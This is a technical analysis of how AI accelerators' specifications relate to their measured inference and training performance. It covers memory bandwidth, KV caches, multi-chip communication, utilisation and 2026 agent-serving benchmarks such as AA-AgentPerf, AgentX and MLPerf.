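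$$T = \max\left(\frac{wN}{B},\; \frac{2Nb}{P}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $w$ is the number of bytes per weight. The formula covers one chip and short conversations.

A 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits has 70 GB of weights, which just fits in an H100's 80 GB. Reading them all once takes 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds. The 140 billion operations needed for one token take 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 48 tokens per second.

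Serving a second user adds almost no time, since the chip has to read the weights anyway. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading at a batch size of $b = wP \div 2B$, or about 295 users. Up to that point, total output rises in proportion to the number of users and nobody's text slows down. Beyond it, each extra user slows the others without raising total output.

The critical batch size is the same for 16-bit models, because their weights take up twice the space and the arithmetic runs at half the speed. For 8-bit models it is about 37 on an H20, 153 on an A100, 313 on a GB300 and 456 on Rubin. An operator with few users would gain little from Rubin's faster arithmetic, but its bandwidth would cut the 20.9 milliseconds to 3.6.

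In prefill, a 1,000-token prompt lets the chip use each weight 1,000 times per read. With 8-bit weights, that is 2,000 operations per byte, which is above every 8-bit ridge point in the table, so H100e is a reasonable guide to prefill speed.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (the experts). This raises the critical batch, because different users' tokens need different experts and the chip ends up reading nearly all of them. If a model uses one expert in $s$ for each token and picks them at random, the expected share of experts that a batch needs is:

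$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^b$$

With 256 experts and 8 used per token, $s$ is 32. One user needs 3% of the experts, but 100 users need 96%. At large batches, an H100 running DeepSeek-V3 would read 18 times as many weights as each token uses. The critical batch rises by the same factor, to more than 5,000.

### The cache of past tokens

The calculation so far leaves out the data that must be read for the conversation itself. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores two sets of numbers per layer, the keys and values, in what is called the KV cache. It reads the whole cache again whenever it produces a new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per user.

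Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key heads and 8 value heads of 128 numbers. Stored at 8 bits each, these numbers take up 16 × 128 × 80 bytes, or about 0.16 MB, per token of context. The model also has 64 query heads, which compare the new token with the old ones. By Erdil's formula, they add 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 operations, or about 2.6 million, per token of context.

| Context per user (tokens) | Cache (GB) | Time to read it (ms) | Arithmetic per new token (ms) | Users who fit on one H100 | Batch at which arithmetic binds |
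|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | – | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 61 | ≈900 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 6 | never |
| 142,000 | 23 | 6.9 | 0.26 | 0 | never |

At 1,000 tokens of context, reading a user's cache takes about two-thirds as long as that user's arithmetic, so the batch must be three times as large as it would be with no cache to read before arithmetic takes as long as memory reads. At about 1,500 tokens, the cache read and the arithmetic take equal time. In longer conversations, each new user adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic can't become the limit at any batch size.

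Memory capacity limits the batch size even earlier. The weights leave 10 GB free on a single H100, enough to hold the cache for 61 users with 1,000 tokens each. The batch of 900 would need 147 GB of cache, which would require spreading the model over at least three H100s.

The last row is a typical request to a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports a median of about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens across 393 recorded coding sessions. The research firm SemiAnalysis collected the sessions, and its analysts Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say that long agent conversations now dominate AI service traffic.

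At the H100's 8-bit peak, prefill for all 142,000 tokens would take about 23 seconds of arithmetic from scratch. But an agent sends nearly the same conversation at each step with a little added, so the operator can keep the old cache and process only what is new. Quilici and colleagues put the share of input that servers can reuse above 95%. At 95% reuse, the arithmetic falls to 1.8 seconds, while reading the cache 444 times for the output takes 3.1 seconds. Whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits the chip therefore depends on whether the operator has the memory capacity to keep old caches, which neither peak throughput nor bandwidth measures.

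Developers can change these ratios by redesigning the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector in place of many keys and values but requires more arithmetic. Llama 3 70B does 16 operations for each byte of an 8-bit cache. A similar count for DeepSeek-V3, which has 128 heads, gives 512, close to the H100's ridge point of 591 and above the A100's. Erdil notes that such models are unusual in that they tend to be limited by arithmetic in long contexts. A forecaster who treats bandwidth as the only limit on inference is therefore also assuming something about how developers will build models.

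### Splitting a model across chips

An operator who wants more than 48 tokens per second per user can divide each weight matrix among several chips, so that each chip reads only its share. The chips then hold partial results, which they must add together and send back to every chip before the next step can begin. This exchange is called an all-reduce. A standard transformer split among many chips needs four all-reduces per layer, one after another.

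Erdil assumes about one microsecond for data to hop from one GPU to the next, and has about $\sqrt{G}$ of the $G$ GPUs take part in each all-reduce. With $L$ layers and hop time $t$, and a batch no larger than the critical one, the time per token becomes:

$$T = 8tL\left(\sqrt{G} - 1\right) + \frac{wN}{GB}$$

The second term shrinks as the operator adds GPUs, but the first grows. For the 8-bit 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, the result is:

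| GPUs | Communication (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 264 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 310 |
| 72 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 197 |

Even if cost doesn't matter, there is a best number of GPUs, which here is about 16. Larger models need more. For 16-bit models on H100s, Erdil gets 26 GPUs for Llama 3 70B and 79 for Google's PaLM-540B.

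With the best number of GPUs, doubling the H100's memory bandwidth would make this model about 33% faster, while halving the hop time would make it about 52% faster. This is a problem for estimates based on specifications, because datasheets give the bandwidth of a chip's links but rarely their delay.

The formula fits the data well for one so simple. It implies that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of model size. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Scaling up from the smallest model by the square root of size gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones.

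The one-microsecond hop is optimistic, though. Erdil uses estimates in NVIDIA's own communication software to derive a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds per all-reduce, plus 1.2 microseconds for each further GPU in a server and 10 for each doubling of the number of servers. With these delays, 16 H100s running this model would produce 173 tokens per second in two ordinary servers and 216 in a single scale-up domain, which is about 25% faster.

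Bandwidth between chips also matters, particularly for large batches, because the data in each all-reduce grows with the number of users while the size of the weights stays the same. For 100 users and a model 10,000 numbers wide, Erdil estimates an extra 16 microseconds per all-reduce inside an H100 server. Over the 320 all-reduces in an 80-layer model, that adds 5 milliseconds to the time needed to generate each token. Between servers, each H100 has 50 GB/s in each direction, a ninth of the 450 GB/s it has over NVLink. Operators who want fast responses therefore often run batches well below the critical size.

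The largest benefit of a big domain probably comes with models that are too large for a few chips to hold comfortably. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in 8 bits. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, so it needs two servers, or 16 GPUs, each reading 42 GB of weights per step. In an eight-GPU B300 server each GPU reads 84 GB, and in a 72-GPU GB300 rack just 9 GB. Whatever time is left before the next token is due can go to reading users' caches. At a given context length, the amount of cache a GPU can hold and read in that time determines how many users it can serve:

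| Required speed (tokens per second per user) | Cache per H100 (GB) | Cache per B300 (GB) | Cache per GB300 in a rack (GB) | GB300 relative to H100 | GB300 relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 196 | 271 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 76 | 151 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 5.9 | 30 | 105 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 75 | 2.7 | 23 | 97 | 36 | 4.3 |

Memory capacity is the limit in the first row, and bandwidth is the limit in the others. The GB300 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory, but it can serve up to 36 times as many users in this comparison. The gap can be this large because each step has a deadline, and reading the weights takes a fixed amount of time on each chip. At 75 tokens per second, the H100 has 13.3 milliseconds per step and spends 12.5 of them reading weights, which leaves only 0.8 milliseconds to serve users.

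The calculation leaves out arithmetic and communication and assumes that every step needs every expert, but measurements show a difference in the same direction. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis tests in which a B200 serving the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130, or 4.4 times as many, in a 72-GPU rack.

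### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that combines these effects into one number per chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li) compares AI hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more than one would expect from raw computing speed.

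The index estimates capacity by modeling each chip's hardware running the same agentic workloads, the long, many-step conversations described above. Scores are relative to the GB300, so a chip that scores 0.5 has half its inference capacity. The accompanying report distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. Concurrency is the number of requests per chip at one time, output speed is tokens per second for each request, and throughput is tokens per second for each chip. Throughput equals concurrency times output speed, and raising concurrency generally lowers output speed.

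Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two of the results. A GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, and a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. Set beside 8-bit H100-equivalents, they look like this:

| Chip | 8-bit H100e | Index (GB300 = 1) | Index relative to H100 |
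|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | ≈0.04 | 1 |
| B300, eight-GPU server | 2.3 | ≈0.53 | ≈13 |
| GB300, 72-GPU rack | 2.5 | 1 | ≈25 |

Both measures rank the chips in the same order, but the gaps between them are very different. By 8-bit throughput, 100,000 H100s equal about 40,000 GB300s, but by the index they equal about 4,000. The gap between the B300 and GB300 grows from 11% to 90%, almost entirely because of the system around the chip, since both use the same generation of silicon.

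The 671-billion-parameter example shows that a factor of 25 is possible even though no line on the two datasheets differs by as much as a factor of eight. Its ratio between the GB300 and the H100 reaches 25 at a little over 70 tokens per second per user. The example can't confirm Epoch AI's numbers, and at that speed its ratio between the GB300 and the B300 is about 4, not 1.9. Adding communication would narrow the mismatch, because the H100s have to exchange data between servers, while both Blackwell systems can stay within one domain.

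Benchmarks on real systems give similarly large factors that vary widely. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack handles up to 15 times as much agentic coding work per megawatt as an eight-GPU H200 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. These are a vendor's best cases. Model size probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 0.8 TB at 4 bits each and fit in the H200 server's 1.1 TB of memory, while Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, which is more than the server can hold.

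That sensitivity is the main weakness of any index of this kind. An older chip's score depends on whether the chosen model fits in its server and on how fast each user's text must arrive. When developers move to larger models, older chips score lower even though the chips haven't changed. H100e avoids this problem, so it is better for long historical series and for training.

H100e fails in the opposite way, by treating some unequal chips as equal. The H100 and H200 both count as 1 because they have the same arithmetic performance, but the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. In the 671-billion-parameter example, with 16 GPUs and 50 tokens per second, H200s could serve 2.2 times as many users as H100s.

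The index is the better starting point for forecasting how many agents a fleet can run, and a range based on several model sizes and speeds would be better than a single score. The choice also affects estimates of total capacity. Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, which Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is based on the index.

### Chips that keep weights on the die

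All of this assumes that the weights sit in memory stacks beside the compute die. Groq's LPU and Cerebras's chips keep them in SRAM on the die. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists both among the few designs that have won real deployment. Cerebras serves models for OpenAI, and NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq chips, which it said at the Hot Chips conference were already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

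If an analyst enters main-memory bandwidth for these chips, the roofline gives zero or a meaningless result. Entering SRAM bandwidth instead is more sensible but doesn't help much. Cerebras rates its WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, at 21,000 TB/s. Two of them could read 70 GB of weights in under 2 microseconds, which would allow about 600,000 tokens per second for one user. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports that Cerebras claims 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B for its newer CS-4 system.

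That is still about seven times the 310 that the simple formula allows for H100s. But the speed must come from somewhere other than the bandwidth figure, which is too high by a factor of more than 200. At 2,300 tokens per second, each token takes 0.43 milliseconds. Divided among the 320 steps that an 80-layer model does in sequence, that leaves about 1.4 microseconds per step. Delay is probably what limits such a system, as it does a large group of GPUs. (If the system drafts several tokens at a time, as many do, each step could take longer.)

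Peak throughput figures are no more reliable. 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese article on inference chips, lists the WSE-3 at 125 PFLOPS, which would make it equal to 126 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If each of the chip's 900,000 cores does eight 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle at around 1.1 GHz, the peak is about 16 PFLOPS, so the published figure very likely includes operations the chip skips because an input is zero. At 16 PFLOPS, a WSE-3 is equal to about 16 H100s, but it has 57 times the area of one H100 die.

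Memory capacity is the most useful specification for forecasting the performance of chips like the WSE-3. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time a chip needs to read everything in its memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds, so an operator who fills the memory is limited to about 42 tokens per second per user. Erdil concludes that fast services on NVIDIA chips usually run short of bandwidth before they run short of space. A WSE-3 can read its full 44 GB in about 2 microseconds, so it runs out of space before bandwidth.

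Caballo Compute's *InferBench* makes the same point with two models in 16 bits. Llama 3 8B takes 16 GB and fits on one WSE-3, but Llama 3 70B, at 140 GB, is too large. In 8 bits, the 70B model fits on two WSE-3s and leaves 18 GB for users' caches, but a single 142,000-token conversation needs 23 GB. A third WSE-3 would make room for two such conversations, while sixteen H100s running the same model could hold about 50.

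Groq's chips are at the other extreme of size. The first generation had 230 MB of SRAM each, so holding 70 GB of weights took more than 300 chips, and one 142,000-token conversation would have needed another hundred. Because the chips only work in groups of hundreds, a per-chip rating is of very little use.

Rating these designs as whole systems makes more sense. An analyst can work out how many chips a given model and its users' caches require, then use the measured output of a system that size. SRAM designs will rate higher for short conversations where speed is worth paying for, and GPUs for long conversations with many users.

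Hybrid systems will make even this harder. 虎嗅网 describes plans to pair Groq's chips with Rubin GPUs, with the GPUs providing memory capacity for long contexts and the Groq chips providing speed. An analyst can't give each chip its own inference score in such a system, because adding Groq chips raises the output of GPUs that have already been counted. For now, this mostly doesn't affect national and global totals, because they leave such chips out. Epoch AI does not track Groq or Cerebras in its chip sales data, so a forecaster who expects either to grow has to add it as a separate line.

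## Checking specifications against measured performance

Utilisation is the number of useful operations per second a chip achieves on a real job, divided by its peak throughput. Peak throughput gives the correct ratio between two chips' performance only if their utilisation is the same. Utilisation varies by a factor of ten or more between jobs. It varies less between chips doing the same job, but still enough that the chip with the higher peak throughput can be the slower one.

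### Utilisation in training

Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This can add as many as two operations per parameter per token. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) excludes this repeated work, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes it. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, which introduced MFU, gives 46.2% MFU and 57.8% HFU for the same run, so a fifth of the chips' operations were repeats. MFU is better for forecasting, because recomputing more results raises HFU without training the model faster.

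For $N$ active parameters, $D$ tokens, $G$ chips, a running time of $t$ seconds and a peak of $P$:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6ND}{G\,t\,P}$$

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B can be used to compare the H100's specified peak with its performance in training. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The run used 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 16,384 GPUs running for 78 days. Dividing the operations by the GPU time gives 341 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 35% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak. Meta measured 41% on 16,384 GPUs during normal running. The average for the whole run is probably lower because it also covers restarts and less efficient stages of training.

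| Run | Chip | Format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | V100 | FP16 | 21% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2021 | A100 | BF16 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | H100 | BF16 | 35% (41% in normal running) |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | H800 | Mostly FP8 | 17% |

The first two figures are estimates from the PaLM paper. The last uses the same calculation as for Llama, with DeepSeek's 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China with slower links and the same 8- and 16-bit arithmetic.

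DeepSeek's chips each did 343 trillion useful operations per second, no more than Meta's, although FP8 doubled their peak. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FP8, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which requires more communication between chips, and the H800's links are slower. But a forecaster who applied Meta's 41% utilization to the FP8 peak would have overestimated DeepSeek's training speed by a factor of 2.4.

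Utilisation doesn't consistently fall as peaks rise. In 16-bit formats, it rose from the V100 to the H100 as training software improved. For newer chips, the best public evidence is MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in version 6.0, slightly more than the 1.5-fold difference in their 4-bit peaks. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 in version 6.1, while its 4-bit peak is 2.3 times as high. If the runs were mostly in 4-bit, utilisation stayed about level from the GB200 to the GB300 and fell by around 14% from the GB300 to Rubin. Both speedups are NVIDIA's best cases, so typical speedups are probably somewhat smaller.

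MLPerf results also show that adding chips need not reduce efficiency much. Quadrupling the number of Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 cut the time for the DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four, which Koparkar describes as 97% efficiency. The hardware failures that interrupt a 78-day run rarely occur during a four-minute one, though.

Utilisation is far lower when chips serve a model. In an excerpt from its MLPerf Inference v6.0 results, NVIDIA lists 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on response time. If that came from the 288-GPU system in the headline of The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, each GPU produced about 8,700 tokens per second. At two operations for each of 37 billion active parameters, that is 640 trillion operations per second, or about 4% of a GB300's 4-bit peak. (The calculation leaves out attention and the work of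 reading prompts.)

### Why a large matrix multiplication misses its peak

Even a single large matrix multiplication, with no network and no memory bottleneck, falls well short of the datasheet. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published measurements for the H100 and AMD's MI300X, in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | BF16 peak | BF16 measured | Share | FP8 peak | FP8 measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
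| H100 | 989 | 720 | 73% | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 620 | 47% | 2,615 | 990 | 38% |

AMD's chip is 32% ahead in BF16 by specification but was 14% behind when measured. Both chips reached a smaller share of their peak performance in FP8 than in BF16.

Power explains most of the H100's shortfall. Each time a transistor switches it uses energy, so a circuit's power draw is roughly:

$$\text{power} \approx \alpha\, C\, V^2 f$$

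Here $f$ is the clock speed, $V$ is the voltage, $C$ is the circuit's capacitance and $\alpha$ is the share of the circuit that switches on each cycle. Running the tensor cores at full load pushes the chip to its power limit, and the chip then lowers its clock speed. At the lowered clock speed that Pedersen and colleagues recorded, the H100 can perform at most 731 trillion operations per second, and SemiAnalysis measured 720 trillion. These figures come from different machines and tests, but together they suggest that the H100's tensor cores were busy nearly all the time, but at a reduced clock speed. The MI300X's larger gap between specified and measured performance probably comes from its software libraries as well as its power limit.

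The numbers in the matrices also affect measured speed, because they change $\alpha$. If successive inputs have mostly the same bits, fewer transistors switch, so the chip draws less power and can keep a higher clock speed. Horace He, then an engineer on Meta's PyTorch team, found in 2024 that an A100 multiplied matrices of random integers about 10% faster than matrices of normally distributed random numbers. A vendor that tests its chip on zeros or small integers can therefore measure a speed that no real model will reach.

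Matrix shape can also reduce measured performance. Software libraries cut the output matrix into tiles, and each SM works on one at a time, so the H100's 132 SMs process 132 tiles in one wave. With tiles of 128 × 256, an output of 1,536 × 2,816 divides into exactly 132 tiles. Adding one row raises the count to 143, which requires two waves, so the job takes up to twice as long for 0.07% more work. Libraries can reduce this loss by choosing other tile sizes. Large matrices need many waves, so a partly filled last wave adds only a small share to their total time.

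In *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2025) ran batches of small matrix multiplications (512 × 64 by 64 × 512) on an H100. The chip reached 53% of its peak with 32 multiplications in a batch and 86% with 512.

### Predicting speed from specifications

The same paper presents NeuSight, a program that predicts how fast a model will run on a GPU it has never been tested on. It starts from the roofline, then multiplies by a predicted utilisation:

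$$\text{utilisation} = a - \frac{b}{\text{number of waves}}$$

A small neural network estimates $a$ and $b$ from the type of operation, the tile size and the chip's specifications, including peak throughput, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and cache size. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, a multiplication with one wave would reach 60% of the roofline, and one with ten waves would reach 87%. NeuSight adds up the predicted times for every operation in the model.

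Lee and colleagues trained their prediction method on GPUs released from 2016 to 2021, then tested it on chips that included the H100. On GPUs missing from the training data, its predictions were off by 8.1% on average and 28.2% at worst. Two earlier methods trained on the same data had average errors of 94% and 724%, mainly because they used a statistical model to predict running times directly, with no physical limit on the predictions. Across all the GPUs, the plain roofline was off by about 31% for inference and 32% for training, which is respectable for a formula with two inputs.

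Most of these tests used 32-bit arithmetic and models of at most 5.3 billion parameters. The average error was 13% for 16-bit multiplications on the H100's tensor cores and 6.7% for training on a single server of four H100s. The paper also forecasts a GPT-3 run on 3,840 servers, but no such cluster was available to check the forecast. The text-generation tests timed only the first token, so they provide little evidence about decode speed and none about agents with long histories.

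For training and prefill, then, a forecaster can do quite well from a datasheet. Serving agents is much harder to predict.

### How the 2026 benchmarks measure serving

Four benchmarks published in 2026 cover serving:

| Benchmark | Workload | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentPerf, June | Recorded coding sessions, 27,000 input tokens per request on average | Agents served at a set speed |
| AgentX, in InferenceX v3, August | 393 recorded coding sessions, up to 1 million tokens of context | Throughput at each speed, per GPU, dollar or megawatt |
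| MLPerf Inference v6.1, September | Fixed sets of questions for several models | Throughput, with and without time limits |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, November | Coding and office tasks sent over a network interface | Throughput at each speed |

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting performance targets. The test doubles the load until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the maximum. The targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro had three tiers. In the easiest, three-quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens per second, and 95% must get their first token within 10 seconds. The middle tier requires 60 tokens per second and a first token within 5 seconds, and the hardest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds.

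The rules allow three techniques that operators use: keeping old KV caches, speculative decoding (a quick method drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass), and running prefill and decode on separate GPUs. Chipmakers can submit their own set-ups, and Artificial Analysis built one where a chipmaker did not.

AgentX has longer conversations. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens and a tenth had more than 272,000 (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). SemiAnalysis replays the sessions on their original schedule at different loads and publishes the code, the logs and an accuracy check for every point.

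MLPerf comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The MLPerf inference tests set no limit on response time in the "offline" scenario but do in others. Companies choose the size of the system they enter, so the winning system may not contain the fastest chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs led on DeepSeek-R1 in version 6.1. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 entries had 288 GPUs. A comparison of chips should at least divide each system's result by its number of chips.

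In the newer MLPerf Endpoints, a separate program sends requests to the system's web address, so the benchmark can also test cloud services. It plots throughput against speed per user as steps because, according to MLCommons (2026), smooth curves between measured points can show performance that no one achieved. Submitters must measure at least seven points per curve, according to Nutanix.

### 57.5 agents against 1.4

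In the AA-AgentPerf launch results, a GB300 reportedly supported 57.5 concurrent agents and an H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. Based on their 8-bit H100-equivalents, the expected ratio is 2.5.

Figures per megawatt provide a check on these counts. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second, roughly 20 times the H200's result. If the GB300 served 57.5 agents at that speed, it drew about 630 W. If it served 41 times as many agents as the H200 per chip but 20 times as many per megawatt, the H200 drew about half as much power, in line with ratings of 700 W for the H200 and about 1,400 W for the GB300. The counts are therefore at least consistent, although NVIDIA applies its own "up to 20x" figure to the hardest tier.

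The table compares what the two chips bring to this model:

| | H200, eight-GPU server | GB300, 72-GPU rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak (trillion OP/s) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Peak in fastest format | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 7.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Memory (GB) | 141 | 280 | 2.0 |
| Memory left after weights (GB) | 41 | 269 | 6.6 |
| Agents per GPU | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |

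Number format matters because the H200 can store 4-bit weights but has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to multiply them in a wider format. This widens the arithmetic gap for prefill to as much as 7.6-fold.

The memory rows assume 4-bit weights, which take up 800 GB, and one copy of the model per server or rack. Each H200 has to hold 100 GB of weights and each GB300 only 11 GB, so the memory left over depends on both the size of the scale-up domain and the memory of each chip. The B200 and B300 provide a good test of this leftover memory estimate. SemiAnalysis counts 192 GB per GPU for the GB200 and 288 GB for the GB300. If the B200 and B300 have the same amounts, a server with eight B300s has 2.04 times as much memory left after the weights as one with eight B200s. Quilici and colleagues observed room for about 43 million tokens on the B300 server and 22 million on the B200 server,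 a ratio of 1.95.

The service threshold, a minimum speed per user, can widen the gap further. An H200 needs 21 milliseconds to read 100 GB of weights, so without speculative decoding, a large batch that uses every expert can't exceed 48 tokens per second per user. The H200 can therefore meet the 20-token tier but would miss the 60-token one. A GB300 reads its share of the weights in 1.4 milliseconds. If the threshold is so high that only the GB300 can meet it, the performance ratio between the two chips becomes infinite.

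None of this yields 41. A lack of memory also seems unlikely to explain the H200's low score in this test. At 1.4 agents per GPU, a whole server held about 11 agents and had about 330 GB free, or 30 GB per agent. At an average of 27,000 tokens, even Llama 3 70B, with its large cache, would need only 4.4 GB per agent. The server would run out of memory only if each GPU kept its own copy of every cache, as happens in some set-ups. In AgentX, which has longer conversations, Quilici and colleagues do attribute the H200's weakness under heavy load to a lack of memory.

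The MI355X is a useful control because it has almost the same 8-bit peak, memory and memory bandwidth as the GB300, and two-thirds of its 4-bit peak. Forkast's figure for it is 3,551 agents per megawatt, 1/26 of the GB300's. That is at most about 5 agents per GPU, if each GPU drew its maximum of 1,400 W, and about 2.2 if it drew 45% of its rated power, as the GB300 seems to have done.

Artificial Analysis built the set-ups for both the MI355X and the H200, and NVIDIA submitted the one for the GB300. In eight-GPU servers, the MI355X served 1.6 to 3.6 times as many agents as the H200, a range that includes the 2.5 expected from their 8-bit throughput. The remaining factor of 11 to 26 is between the MI355X and the GB300, which has nearly the same chip specifications but a domain nine times as large and software that NVIDIA tuned. The larger domain accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in Epoch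 AI's Inference Performance Index and 4.4 in the SemiAnalysis test on DeepSeek R1. That leaves a factor of between 2.6 and 14 for tuning and faster 4-bit arithmetic. Artificial Analysis warned at the time that the MI355X and H200 might have more room to improve because their makers hadn't tuned the set-ups.

This result is more encouraging for specifications than the gap between 41 and 2.5 alone. The split is rough because it relies on a trade-press figure and a guess about power.

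Artificial Analysis has since replaced the agent counts with a curve of total throughput against speed. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes input tokens that the server reads from its cache in that throughput. An agent's input is often a hundred times as long as its output, so these totals will be far larger than the output tokens per second that other benchmarks report.

### One pair of chips, many ratios

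Rubin and the GB300 both come in 72-GPU racks, and NVIDIA tunes both, so comparing them removes two of the problems above. The ratios still vary widely:

| Measure | Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|
| 4-bit peak | 2.3 |
| 8-bit peak | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 |
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | Up to 2 |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | 1.95; up to 3.7 |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, Kimi K3 | 28 per GPU, 11 per kilowatt |
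| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 30 per megawatt |

The lower MLPerf Inference figure comes from HardverFokusz.hu and the higher one from NVIDIA. They probably refer to different models or scenarios. NVIDIA's AgentX figure is for a demanding speed of 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when NVIDIA announced it in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

The Endpoints result shows that such large ratios come from comparing GPUs that are serving different numbers of requests. NVIDIA (2026) discloses that 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second for 1,024 simultaneous requests, while 48 GB300s produced 2,210 for 48 requests. Each Rubin GPU was serving 32 requests, and each GB300 was serving one. NVIDIA's headline figure is "over 10x" because it divides throughput by power, and the Rubin system used about 3.2 kW per GPU, compared with 1.25 kW for the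 GB300 system.

Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second per user, counting the wait for the first token. The GB300's nearest qualifying measurement was at 56.2. The benchmark gives no credit for extra users it could have served at speeds between 50 and 56.2, so its true score at 50 is probably higher. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but Rubin's was provisional. NVIDIA reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two smaller models.

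Requiring a minimum speed magnifies hardware differences near the point where the older chip starts to fall short of it. In the results without such a requirement, Rubin's lead is close to what its specifications suggest.

### How far software moves a score

In the most extreme example, AMD (2026) says that the MI355X's performance on DeepSeek V4 rose more than a hundredfold in less than a month, with no change to the chip. The gain was this large mostly because performance started very low. DeepSeek V4 had just come out, and existing software handled its new kind of attention poorly. Still, an analyst who measured the chip in the first week would have rated it at about 1% of the performance it reached a month later.

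On more mature software the gains are smaller. NVIDIA's entries in MLPerf Inference improved by up to 1.6 times between April and September 2026. Quilici and colleagues list dozens of changes that developers made while using AgentX as a target, among them these:

| Change | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| Force decode steps between prefills | +141% |
| Move old caches to the server's ordinary memory instead of recomputing them | +82% |
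| Stop compiling a new program for each conversation length | +27% |
| Use a faster attention routine on AMD chips | +5% |

The first of these also raised the typical wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds, so its result would not have counted in a benchmark that limits this wait to 10 seconds.

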